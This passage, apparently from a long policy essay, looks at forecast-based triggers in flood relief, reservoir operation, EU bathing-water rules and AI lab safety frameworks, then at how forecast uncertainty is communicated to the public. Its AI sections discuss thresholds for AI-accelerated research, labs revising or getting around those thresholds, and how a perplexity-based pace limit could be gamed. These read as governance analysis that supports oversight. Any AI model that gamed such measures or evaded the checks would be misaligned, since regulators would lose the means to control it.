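A 2024 US law tells the Corps to use forecasts in its updated manuals as far as practicable, but Talbot and Yeates don't expect the method to work everywhere. Forecasts of heavy rain are best in the West, where long bands of moist air from the Pacific bring most of it, and worse in the central and south-eastern states, where thunderstorms and tropical weather matter more. A dam there would need its own curve, and forecasts for some dams may be too poor for any curve to help.

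### Discounted samples at the beach

In the first two cases, a forecast triggers the release of money or water. European bathing-water law instead uses prediction to decide which measurements count against a beach. Authorities rate each bathing site "excellent", "good", "sufficient" or "poor" based on the bacteria in its water samples. According to the European Environment Agency, they must take at least four samples a season and combine results from the latest four seasons, so a rating can depend on as few as 16 samples. One heavy rainstorm that washes sewage into the sea on a sampling day can affect a beach's rating for four years.

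The European Union's *Directive 2006/7/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) lets an authority disregard a sample taken during "short-term pollution". This is contamination with a clear cause that normally lasts no more than about 72 hours and that the authority has procedures to predict. To disregard the sample, the authority must have early warning and monitoring in place, keep bathers out of the water with a warning or, where necessary, a ban, and work on the causes of the pollution. It must also take an extra sample to confirm that the episode is over, and replace the disregarded sample with one taken seven days after the episode ends.

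Over the four seasons, an authority may discard up to 15% of its scheduled samples or one per season, whichever is more. The share it may discard is therefore largest where it takes the fewest samples. With the minimum of 16 samples, 15% is only 2.4, so the limit is four, a quarter of the total. A beach with 20 samples a season has 80 in all and can discard 12, or 15%.

For example, suppose a coastal beach has 12 samples with 50 *E. coli* bacteria per 100 millilitres and four, taken after storms, with 1,000. The authority uses the average and spread of the samples' logarithms to estimate the level that the water exceeds about a tenth of the time. A "sufficient" rating requires that level to be no higher than 500. Here it is nearly 600, so the beach is "poor". If the authority predicted all four episodes, warned bathers and met the other conditions, it can replace the four storm samples. If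 the replacements also have 50, the beach is "excellent" for *E. coli*.

An authority therefore has a strong reason to build a forecasting system, and bathers gain from the warnings. But a warning helps the rating only if the polluted day is also a sampling day. With four samples a season, most pollution episodes will not affect the rating, so authorities have less incentive to warn of them, although they must still run an early warning system. An authority might also be tempted to warn too readily around sampling days, because an unnecessary warning does it little harm, while a bad sample taken without a warning counts in full. The cap limits how much it could gain this way. The Directive does not fix a probability or lead time for the predictions, so authorities can set their own threshold for issuing a warning.

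A discounted rating also describes the water only on days when bathers have not been warned to stay out. It is useful to families that check the warnings, but it misleads those that look only at the "excellent" sign.

### Who sets, overrides and revises the trigger

| | Bangladesh, 2020 | Lake Mendocino | EU bathing waters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | River above 20.35 m at one gauge | Lake above 111,000 acre-feet | Short-term pollution at a site |
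| Lead time | 10 days, then 5 | Up to 15 days in the model, 5 in the manual | Not fixed |
| Probability | Above 50% for readiness, none given for release | Rises with lead time in the model, none in the manual | Not fixed |
| Action | Cash to poor households | Hold or release water | Warn or ban bathers, then discount the sample |
| Money or authority | UN emergency fund | Operating manual | EU law |
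| Who sets the threshold | The relief agencies, jointly | The researchers in the model, the Corps in the manual | Local authorities for warnings, EU law for the cap |
| Who can override it | Nobody, once the release stage is met | The Corps' water manager | The authority can choose not to discount, but can't exceed the cap |
| How it changes | New agreement between the agencies | Temporary exceptions, then a new manual | EU legislation |

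The agencies in Bangladesh could commit in advance to paying on a forecast because a mistaken payment does little damage. At Lake Mendocino a mistake can flood a town or waste a summer's water, so the Corps kept a person in charge. The bathing rules have a problem that the other two cases mostly avoid, which is that the authority that predicts the pollution also benefits from having predicted it. Lawmakers therefore did not let the authority decide how many samples to discount.

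Revision took longest where the threshold was part of a legal text. The Corps revised Lake Mendocino's manual in 1986 and 2011 without changing the flood rules, which dated from the 1950s. The bathing-water law of 2006 replaced one from 1976. The European Commission's March 2025 review found that the law worked but needed modernising, and recommended, among other things, covering more pollutants and monitoring all year (Water News Europe's *European Commission* (2025)). Surfrider Foundation Europe, a campaign group that wanted a full rewrite, was disappointed that the Commission planned only targeted updates (*Briefing note on the potential for enhanced implementation of the BWD* (2025)).

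The Corps' temporary exceptions were the quickest way around this. Each one had an end date and left the permanent rule in force, so operators could test forecasts for a winter before anyone settled the final rule. The trials also produced the evidence that the Corps later used to change the manual. An AI trigger would probably need a similar arrangement, because its thresholds may be out of date within a year.

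## Forecasts in AI law and lab safety frameworks

AI safety rules began mostly as promises about tests of finished models and have only recently started to include forecasts. Few of these forecasts come with a date or a percentage. In April 2026 and again in July, Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In November it announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

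### Measured triggers and forecast triggers

An *if-then commitment* ties an action to a measured capability. For example, a lab might commit not to release a model without certain safeguards if tests show that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out the idea. A forecast trigger ties the same action to the probability that a model will reach the capability by a stated date.

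Outsiders can check a measured trigger by repeating the test on the existing model. The lab also avoids spending money or delaying a harmless model because a forecaster wrongly expected it to be dangerous. But if safeguards take, say, nine months to build, the test result comes too late unless the lab holds the model back while it builds them. A measured trigger therefore works best alongside a promise to pause. Even during a pause, someone could steal the model, because its files already exist.

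The economist Jason Abaluck raises a second objection in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). He argues that measured capabilities may be poor proxies for danger, and that a dangerous change may already have happened in an ability nobody was testing. Forecasters can use evidence that no test covers, such as a lab's research plans. But nobody can check their forecasts until the forecast date has passed, and a lab that forecasts its own models has reasons to understate the risk.

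Labs have tried to get lead time from their measurements by adding a margin. Anthropic's early policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Setting this buffer requires a forecast of how much more a model will be able to do after that increase. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not been designed to establish the buffer and that it had no technique for predicting one confidently. It dropped the fixed figure and relied on rough estimates instead, though it expected that quantitative predictions might become necessary later (Anthropic (2026) records these changes). Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind similarly sets an "alert threshold" on its tests, low enough to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round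 of testing.

### The EU's request for dates

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Under Measure 1.1 of the safety chapter, signatories define systemic risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds "the highest systemic risk tier already reached by any of their existing models". The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies, and signatories must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

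Few other rules ask AI companies to forecast anything, but this one leaves them a lot of room in how they do it. A company can comply by writing "between 2027 and 2029", but a security chief can't compare that range with her cost-loss ratio because it has no probability attached. Each company also defines its own tiers, so two companies that give the same date may be forecasting different abilities.

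A common set of questions would solve the second problem. In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, where the signatories meet the European Commission's AI Office, discussed a forecasting exercise in which companies would answer questions twice a year and see anonymised totals for the industry. A company could then find out that it expects a dangerous capability a year later than its rivals do, and examine why. Anonymity might make the answers franker, but it would also prevent outsiders from scoring any one company, and a regulator could not attach a trigger to a total for which no single company is responsible. Updating forecasts twice a year is also rather slow for safeguards that take nine months to build.

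CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary of the meeting on 17 July 2026, does not mention the exercise. At the meeting, the AI Office discussed monitoring how people use models after release. It also warned companies about "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go ahead because a competitor has released something unsafe, and wanted them used only in exceptional circumstances.

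Companies can meet the forecasting request without publishing any dates. They give their full frameworks to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary. Anthropic's main safety policy contains no date or probability for reaching any of its thresholds, and Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents.

### METR's model estimate

METR, the research organisation behind the task-length benchmark, drafted *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which a company could adapt. It is written as if by an imaginary developer, and METR does not present it as an ideal. One of its tiers concerns cyberattacks. A model reaches that tier when it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

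The developer must have strong security against theft *before developing* a model that reaches this tier. But a model's tier is determined by testing it, so the developer can obey the rule only by predicting, before training, whether the model will reach the tier. METR's template for the timeline estimate provides a format for that prediction. It has blanks for the chance of exceeding the current highest tier within some number of months, for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates, and for the reasons. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a one in ten chance that the lab will have exceeded that tier. The table fills in the blanks with invented entries.

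| Blank | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Chance within a stated period | 20% within 9 months |
| 10th percentile | 7 months |
| 50th percentile (median) | 14 months |
| 90th percentile | 27 months |
| Justification | Our best model solves two-hour challenges half the time, and that length has doubled every 7 months |
| Assumptions | Computing power keeps growing at this year's rate, and we don't pause |
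| Uncertainties | AI may speed up our own research, and challenges may be easier than real attacks |

The justification lets a reader check the dates. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, or 14 months at the recent pace. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, the lab would reach eight hours in seven months, the forecast's 10th percentile. A reader who expects AI to speed up research can use these assumptions to work out how far to move the estimate.

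METR leaves the length of the stated period open. The most useful choice is the time the lab needs to build the safeguards. A lab that reported only its chance of crossing the threshold within three months could publish a reassuringly low number when it no longer had enough time to build them.

### An illustration: nine months to build the safeguards

Suppose that the lab in the table needs nine months and 10 million dollars to build its safeguards. Having the model without them would do 200 million dollars of damage on average, so the cost-loss ratio is 5%. All these figures are invented.

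Under the cost-loss rule, the lab should start on the safeguards now, because they take nine months and the chance of crossing within that time is 20%, four times the lab's 5% threshold. A manager who reads only the median forecast of 14 months will think the lab can wait five months. The table compares different starting dates, using a smooth curve drawn through the 20% point and the median.

| When the lab starts | When the safeguards are ready | Chance that the model arrives first |
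|---|---|---|
| Three months ago | 6 months from now | 5% |
| Today | 9 months from now | 20% |
| In three months | 12 months from now | 38% |
| In five months | 14 months from now | 50% |

The manager who waits for the median plans for an even chance of being late.

The 20% is easy to misread because it is also the chance that the safeguards will come too late even if the lab starts today. The benefit of starting today is the difference between the rows. Compared with waiting five months, it cuts the chance of being late by 30 percentage points, which is worth 60 million dollars on average. The lab would waste at most 10 million dollars, if it never needed the safeguards. Even if the forecasters overstated the 30 points fivefold, the lab should still start today. To reduce the remaining 20% risk, it needs a quicker measure, such as postponing the training run.

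The first row shows the advantage of a standing rule. If the forecasters held the same view three months ago, they would have put the chance of crossing within nine months at about 5%, and a lab that had already agreed to act at 5% would have started around then.

### How the labs define their thresholds

Three large labs have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and they define them differently.

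Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic will "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

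The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. For AI that improves itself, OpenAI's leading indicator of the Critical level is a superhuman AI research scientist. The lagging indicator is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

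| | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Compared with | Can a forecast meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress twice as fast | Progress without much AI help | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Progress five times as fast | 2024 | No, but a superhuman AI researcher also counts |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Progress substantially faster, for example twice | 2020 to 2024 | No |
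| METR's model text, August 2025 | Researchers work more than twice as fast, or the model completes eight-hour projects half the time | Work without the model | No, but safeguards must come first |

METR's "twice as fast" refers to the speed of researchers and Anthropic's to the speed of progress, and the difference is large. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms improve threefold, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two normal years, an 81-fold gain, into one. If computing power still grew only threefold that year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

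Researchers have to speed up by more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast as usual and assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally. Labour would then have to speed up by roughly the square of the improvement in algorithms, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts the figure needed today at perhaps ten. She calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff have informally reported about twelve. A lab could therefore pass the tier in METR's text long before it reached Anthropic's threshold. Readers had confused productivity with progress in Anthropic's own policy, and in April 2026 the company settled on progress.

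The July change dealt with a subtler case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI prevents the slowdown. AI has then doubled progress compared with what would have happened, but progress is not accelerating. Anthropic decided not to count this because it wants the threshold to mark the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects labs to change a threshold or otherwise get around it when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on a model that is obviously risky but technically below it. He would rather see them honour the threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. Anthropic publishes a dated list of its changes, as a weather service does for its models, so outsiders can at least see which definition applied when. The July version was still current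 when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic announced its decision about the threshold in documents for its planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a big acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged, with uncertainty, not to meet the threshold.

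These two judgments can both be right, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's whole trend. The case for allowing a forecast here is strong because benchmarks show that models are improving faster only after the research behind those models is finished. A lab that waits for the benchmark will start its safeguards after the acceleration it wanted to prepare for.

Measuring the acceleration was no easier than forecasting it here. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted report and calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold on 15 July. Most of the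 relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's October estimate of a doubling has a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, interprets the estimate as showing that Anthropic had already passed 2. The range is too wide to settle that, but it would support a probability, for example that Anthropic has more likely than not passed 2. A lab whose safeguards cost little compared with the possible harm should not need more certainty than that.

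Anthropic's announcement falls well short of METR's template, though. Zinner points out that it doesn't identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Outsiders therefore can't judge the forecast now or score it later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including, Zinner notes, forecasts of how future models would perform. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true of some of it, but a date range and a percentage would reveal much less than the measurements behind them.

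### From a promised pause to public goals

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a promise in the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. This made forecasts less necessary, because a lab that keeps such a promise stops until the safeguards are ready, even if it did not expect to reach that level so soon.

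In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer pauses while others go on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may be less safe. Its own plans became public goals, "not hard commitments", which it promised to grade openly. It still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will very soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and it must then match them. Otherwise, it may pause but has not promised to.

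This makes the forecast more important. A lab that doesn't expect to stop has to prepare before it reaches the threshold, so it needs to forecast roughly how much time it has and how long its safeguards will take. Anthropic has published some forecasts of the second kind. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that does at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme together. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of meeting the target date of 1 January 2027, and it finished on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. A list of such goals, each with a date and a percentage probability, would show how well the lab predicts its own safety work. One goal with "moderate confidence" is too little to judge by.

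The measures that Anthropic plans at the automated-research threshold include recording all critical AI development activity, ambitious security projects and outside review of its risk reports, but not a halt in releases. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A customer or regulator who had read the policy closely would have known that a pause was possible, but not what would trigger or end it.

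### Perplexity as a yardstick

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law on the pace of AI as well as on particular models. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes, among other things, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) had already reported in October that Anthropic planned to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027. A speed limit needs an agreed way to measure speed, and the two leading American labs disagree about one candidate measure.

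On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested measure is *perplexity*, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

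Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Before each word in a passage, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that did come next. If it gave the first of two words a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

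Perplexity has some of a river gauge's advantages as a trigger. It is a single number that any lab could calculate on the same hidden text, even during training. It is also easier to forecast than most measures of AI, since it falls fairly smoothly as labs use more computing power and data. Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, helped establish that pattern in 2020.

Kaplan answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. This method rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab held back by a perplexity limit could therefore use more reinforcement learning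 and build more dangerous models with the same perplexity. Relief agencies don't have this problem with floods, because their choice of gauge doesn't affect how high the Jamuna rises.

Kaplan's objection is serious for a limit that labs have a reason to get around. It matters less for a forecast that uses perplexity as one of several inputs, and the proposed limits could also combine perplexity with tests of what models can do. Neither side has proposed a probability or a lead time, so OpenAI's plan remains an if-then commitment with a new measurement.

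### Abaluck's tripwire

Under Abaluck's June 2026 proposal, regulators would step in when the forecast probability of a disaster passed a set level. A government agency or an outside body would run several forecasting systems, built on leading AI models, with read-only access to every major lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would forecast the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the lab carried on as planned. The most natural response to a high forecast would be to pause the development of more advanced models while people carried out a safety audit.

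Regulators could trust such a probability only if the event behind it was clear. Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market, and fixes five parts:

| Part | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI releases GPT-7 to all users of its programming interface before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people |
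| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place and people covered | Anywhere in the world, human deaths |
| Role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

Most AI forecasts lack the first and last parts. The first part, the condition, makes the forecast apply to a plan that a regulator can still forbid. The last part stops the forecast from counting an attack that would have happened anyway, though investigators might need years to establish what part a model played. The example also has a fixed deadline, so attackers would have 17 months if OpenAI released the model in January 2028 but only 12 if it released it at the end of May. Setting the deadline twelve months after release would make the forecasts comparable.

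Unlike weather forecasts, these forecasts can become impossible to check. If the tripwire works, the regulator forbids the release on which the forecast was conditional, and nobody finds out whether the probability was right. Abaluck proposes having the same systems forecast more frequent events, such as release dates, the test scores of unreleased models and smaller security incidents. Predicting release dates well would not prove that a system can predict attacks, but a system that predicts them badly should not be used to stop a training run. He also accepts that AI forecasters do not yet match the best human ones, and would add superforecasters' predictions until they do.

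Abaluck does not settle what probability should trigger action. He thinks a chance above 10% of human extinction within a year would call for immediate action, but by the cost-loss rule, a far smaller chance would justify a pause that delays progress by some months. For several risks at once, he suggests a rule fixed in advance, such as using the highest probability. That rule is simple, but it would count ten separate 2% risks as 2%, even though the chance of at least one occurring is about 18% if they are independent.

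His proposal also includes a way to end the pause, which most if-then commitments lack. Development resumes when the forecast probability of disaster, *given that the lab resumes*, has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. Without the waiting period, a forecast that hovers around the limit could stop and restart a lab every few days. The condition for resuming would also give the lab a reason to work on safeguards during the pause, since time alone wouldn't lower the probability.

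Abaluck acknowledges that a high probability would show regulators that they should act but not which action to take. To choose between an audit, tighter access to the model and a full pause, they would need a forecast for each option.

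## Communicating uncertainty

A trigger works only if the people acting on it understand the forecast as the forecasters meant it. In spring 1997, officials in Grand Forks, North Dakota, had seven weeks' notice of a major flood. Most of the city still flooded, partly because officials thought the forecast was far more exact than it was.

On 28 February 1997 the National Weather Service published two possible crests for the Red River at East Grand Forks, across the river from Grand Forks: 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet if the usual amount did. The record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet. City officials prepared the dikes for 52 feet, three feet above the higher figure. The dikes broke on 18 April, and four days later the river peaked at 54.35 feet, according to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*. The agency's *Executive Summary* puts the damage around the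 two cities at 3.6 billion dollars, with no deaths directly due to the flooding.

The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, part of the agency's own review, explains that the 49 feet was roughly a median, with an even chance of the river going above or staying below it, rather than an upper limit. The river had reached or passed the higher outlook figure in 6 of the 12 years with an outlook since 1980.

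Pielke's *Who decides* (1999) examined how people had used the forecast. *El Niño Policy Issues*, in Oceanography in the 21st Century, quotes his May 1997 interviews with decision makers along the river. Some took the two figures as the lowest and highest possible crests, some expected exactly 49 feet, and others allowed for an error of one to six feet. Pielke could not say who was right, because the outlook gave no figure for its uncertainty. Forecasters could have estimated one from past errors. The National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003) notes that earlier flood forecasts there had been wrong by about 10%, or 5 feet on a 49-foot crest. If those errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 feet, the river had about a 27% chance of passing 52 feet.

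Experience and repetition made the 49-foot forecast look more certain. In 1979 the Weather Service had also forecast 49 feet and had missed by only 0.2 feet. In 1997 it repeated the figure in March and again after a blizzard on 5 and 6 April, before it had calculated the effect of the new snow. Residents concluded that the blizzard had made no difference. Between 14 and 18 April the forecast rose to 50, 52 and finally 54 feet, and crews kept adding "just one more foot" to the dikes until it was too late to do anything else. The forecasters had estimated the flow of water well but made a mistake in converting it to height, because the river had never been measured above its 1979 level.

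Stating a range might not have saved Grand Forks, since the city may not have been able to build dikes to 55 feet in time. But officials who knew that 52 feet had a one in four chance of being too low could have moved more property out, or given up some streets to protect others, as Fargo did upstream. Households did respond to a clear message, and flood insurance sales jumped after the Weather Service said in March that people would see "more water than you've ever seen before". *Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, a later review of the whole warning system, also criticizes how forecasters handled uncertainty.

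After the flood, the Weather Service began to publish the chance of different crest levels. In 2013 its spring outlook for Fargo gave a range of 38 to 42 feet, the top of which would have been a record. Volunteers filled more than a million sandbags, and the preparations cost over 2 million dollars, according to MPR News' *Myriad factors led to off-base Fargo-Moorhead flood predictions* (2013). The river barely passed 33 feet, and some residents complained about the waste. CBS News reported the outlook as "an early forecast of 40 feet", the middle of the range, and anyone who remembered only that number would think the forecast had missed by seven feet. The spending may still have been sensible. If the sandbags could have prevented 40 million dollars of damage in a record flood, the cost-loss ratio was 5%.

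### What people think "30%" means

In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). People could choose rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, which is what meteorologists mean. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the correct answer, but only a fifth to a third of people in each European city did. Most Europeans preferred "30% of the time", and in all four European cities the correct answer was the one people most often picked as the worst of the three.

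Exposure to rain percentages doesn't explain much about who understood them. New Yorkers had heard them since 1965 and the Greek media did not use them, but Amsterdam had had them since 1975 and did no better than cities without them. People who had lived with them for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right answer (a correlation of 0.2). Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the forecasts for leaving out what the 30% is a percentage of. On its website, the Dutch weather service explained its percentages partly as the forecasters' certainty and partly as the number of regions that would get rain.

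Misreading a chance of rain as the share of the time or region that will get rain can matter less than it seems to. When asked how high the chance of rain must be before they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand, people who chose the correct meaning said 56% on average, those who chose time said 54%, and those who chose region said 51%. But someone who thinks rain is certain, and is unsure only where or how long it will fall, will misjudge a decision that depends on whether it rains at all. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn reports that many Americans still took a 20% chance of rain to mean that it would rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time.

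### Salting the roads

People who misunderstand how a percentage is defined may still decide at least as well with it as without it. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, tested this with a game adapted from Roulston, Bolton and colleagues' *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*. They asked 304 students to run a road maintenance company through 120 imaginary winter nights. Salting the roads cost 1,000 dollars, and leaving them unsalted cost 6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so the cost-loss ratio was 17%. Students who finished with enough imaginary money won a few real dollars.

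Every student saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group saw only this. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The fourth got advice from a computer aid that recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. The table gives results for the 150 students who began with the more accurate forecasts. The extra cost is the average nightly cost above that of the best possible choices.

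| Shown with the temperature | Extra cost | Trust, out of 5 | Salted when the chance was 10–16% | Did not salt when it was 17–23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.1 | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 2.2 | 22% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.6 | 10% | 65% |
| Frequency | $205 | 2.8 | 21% | 54% |

Students who saw the chance of freezing made decisions that cost less and trusted the forecast more, and it made little difference whether they saw it as a percentage or a frequency. They also responded better when Joslyn and LeClerc doubled the average forecast error, which made a freeze more likely on most nights. They salted more often, while students without it salted less.

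However, only the students who began with good forecasts benefited. For the other 134, who began with the poor forecasts, the format made no difference, even after the forecasts improved. A forecaster who has already lost her users' trust may not be able to regain it by adding percentages.

The last column is more worrying for anyone forecasting rare disasters. Students who saw a percentage often did nothing when the chance was 17 to 23%, although they should have salted. In this game, ignoring a 20% chance costs only 200 dollars more on average than salting. But students who said they used a cut-off put it at about 30%, and only two of the 155 who saw probabilities described anything like a cost-loss calculation. A lab manager with a similar cut-off and a cost-loss ratio of 5% might ignore a 25% chance of a theft, although the expected loss would be five times the cost of preventing it.

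Joslyn and LeClerc found that explaining the advice, either with the arithmetic or by describing why it saves money in the long run, did not improve decisions. Giving students both the advice and the probability reduced the average cost from $1,121 a night to between $1,034 and $1,054. Students given both still failed to salt on more than half the nights when the probability was just above the threshold. This is a good reason to agree on a trigger beforehand, because it commits people to acting at a probability that will feel too low on the day.

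### False alarms and trust

The same game can test whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, as Roulston and Smith assume in their model. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, gave 388 students a version with a penalty of 5,000 dollars, so salting was the better choice when the chance of freezing was above 20%. The computer aid recommended salting above a 10, 20, 30 or 40% chance, depending on the group. A false alarm was a recommendation to salt on a night that stayed above freezing. Half of the students with the aid also saw the probability of freezing.

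| Aid recommended salting above | False alarms among its recommendations | Cost per night, advice alone | Cost per night, advice and probability | Trust, advice alone | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Students with no aid paid 1,084 dollars a night, and the advice with the most false alarms saved no money compared with that. Trust, rated on a six-point scale, rose slightly as false alarms fell. But students followed the advice most closely at thresholds of 20 and 30%, and less closely at 40%, when the aid advised leaving roads unsalted on risky nights. At every threshold, adding the probability to the advice saved more money than raising the threshold from 20 to 30% did.

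A forecaster worried about false alarms should therefore try publishing the probability before raising the warning threshold. The experiment covered only a narrow range of error rates, though, since even the most cautious aid was wrong more than half the time. Students who lose imaginary money may also forgive false alarms more readily than a family that has spent a night in a shelter unnecessarily.

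### Numbers, words and pictures

*Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger et al., 2022), a "living" review that the reviewers keep adding to, covers 327 studies and supports giving the public numerical probabilities. People can generally use a probability, but they interpret words such as "likely" very differently, so a forecaster who uses such a word should print the percentage beside it. The evidence on graphics is more mixed. The best graphic depends on the question the user has to answer, which is a reason to test several with real users, as FLARE's team did with its email.

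Speakers are also bad at judging whether listeners have understood the probability they meant. The UN's climate panel defines "very unlikely" as a chance of less than 10%, but readers tend to interpret such phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intends unless they see the number.

Newer work has mostly added advice about context. Heggli, Hatchett and colleagues, in *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support*, suggest pairing a probability graphic with the likely impacts and the steps people can take to prevent harm. Craig (2025), in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, reviewed earlier reviews of risk communication and found that most came from the health field and leaned towards North America and Europe. A format that works for American patients may not suit a minister in another country making decisions about AI.

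### The hurricane cone

The best-known graphic of forecast uncertainty is the US National Hurricane Center's cone, which starts at the storm and widens over the next five days. The agency bases the width on its past forecast errors, so that the middle of the storm stays inside the cone about two-thirds of the time.

The cone covers only the likely path of the storm's centre, and in about a third of cases the centre leaves it. Many people treat the edge of the cone as the edge of the danger, although strong winds, heavy rain and the surge of seawater can reach far beyond it. The cone widens because uncertainty about the path grows, but some people think it means the storm itself will grow.

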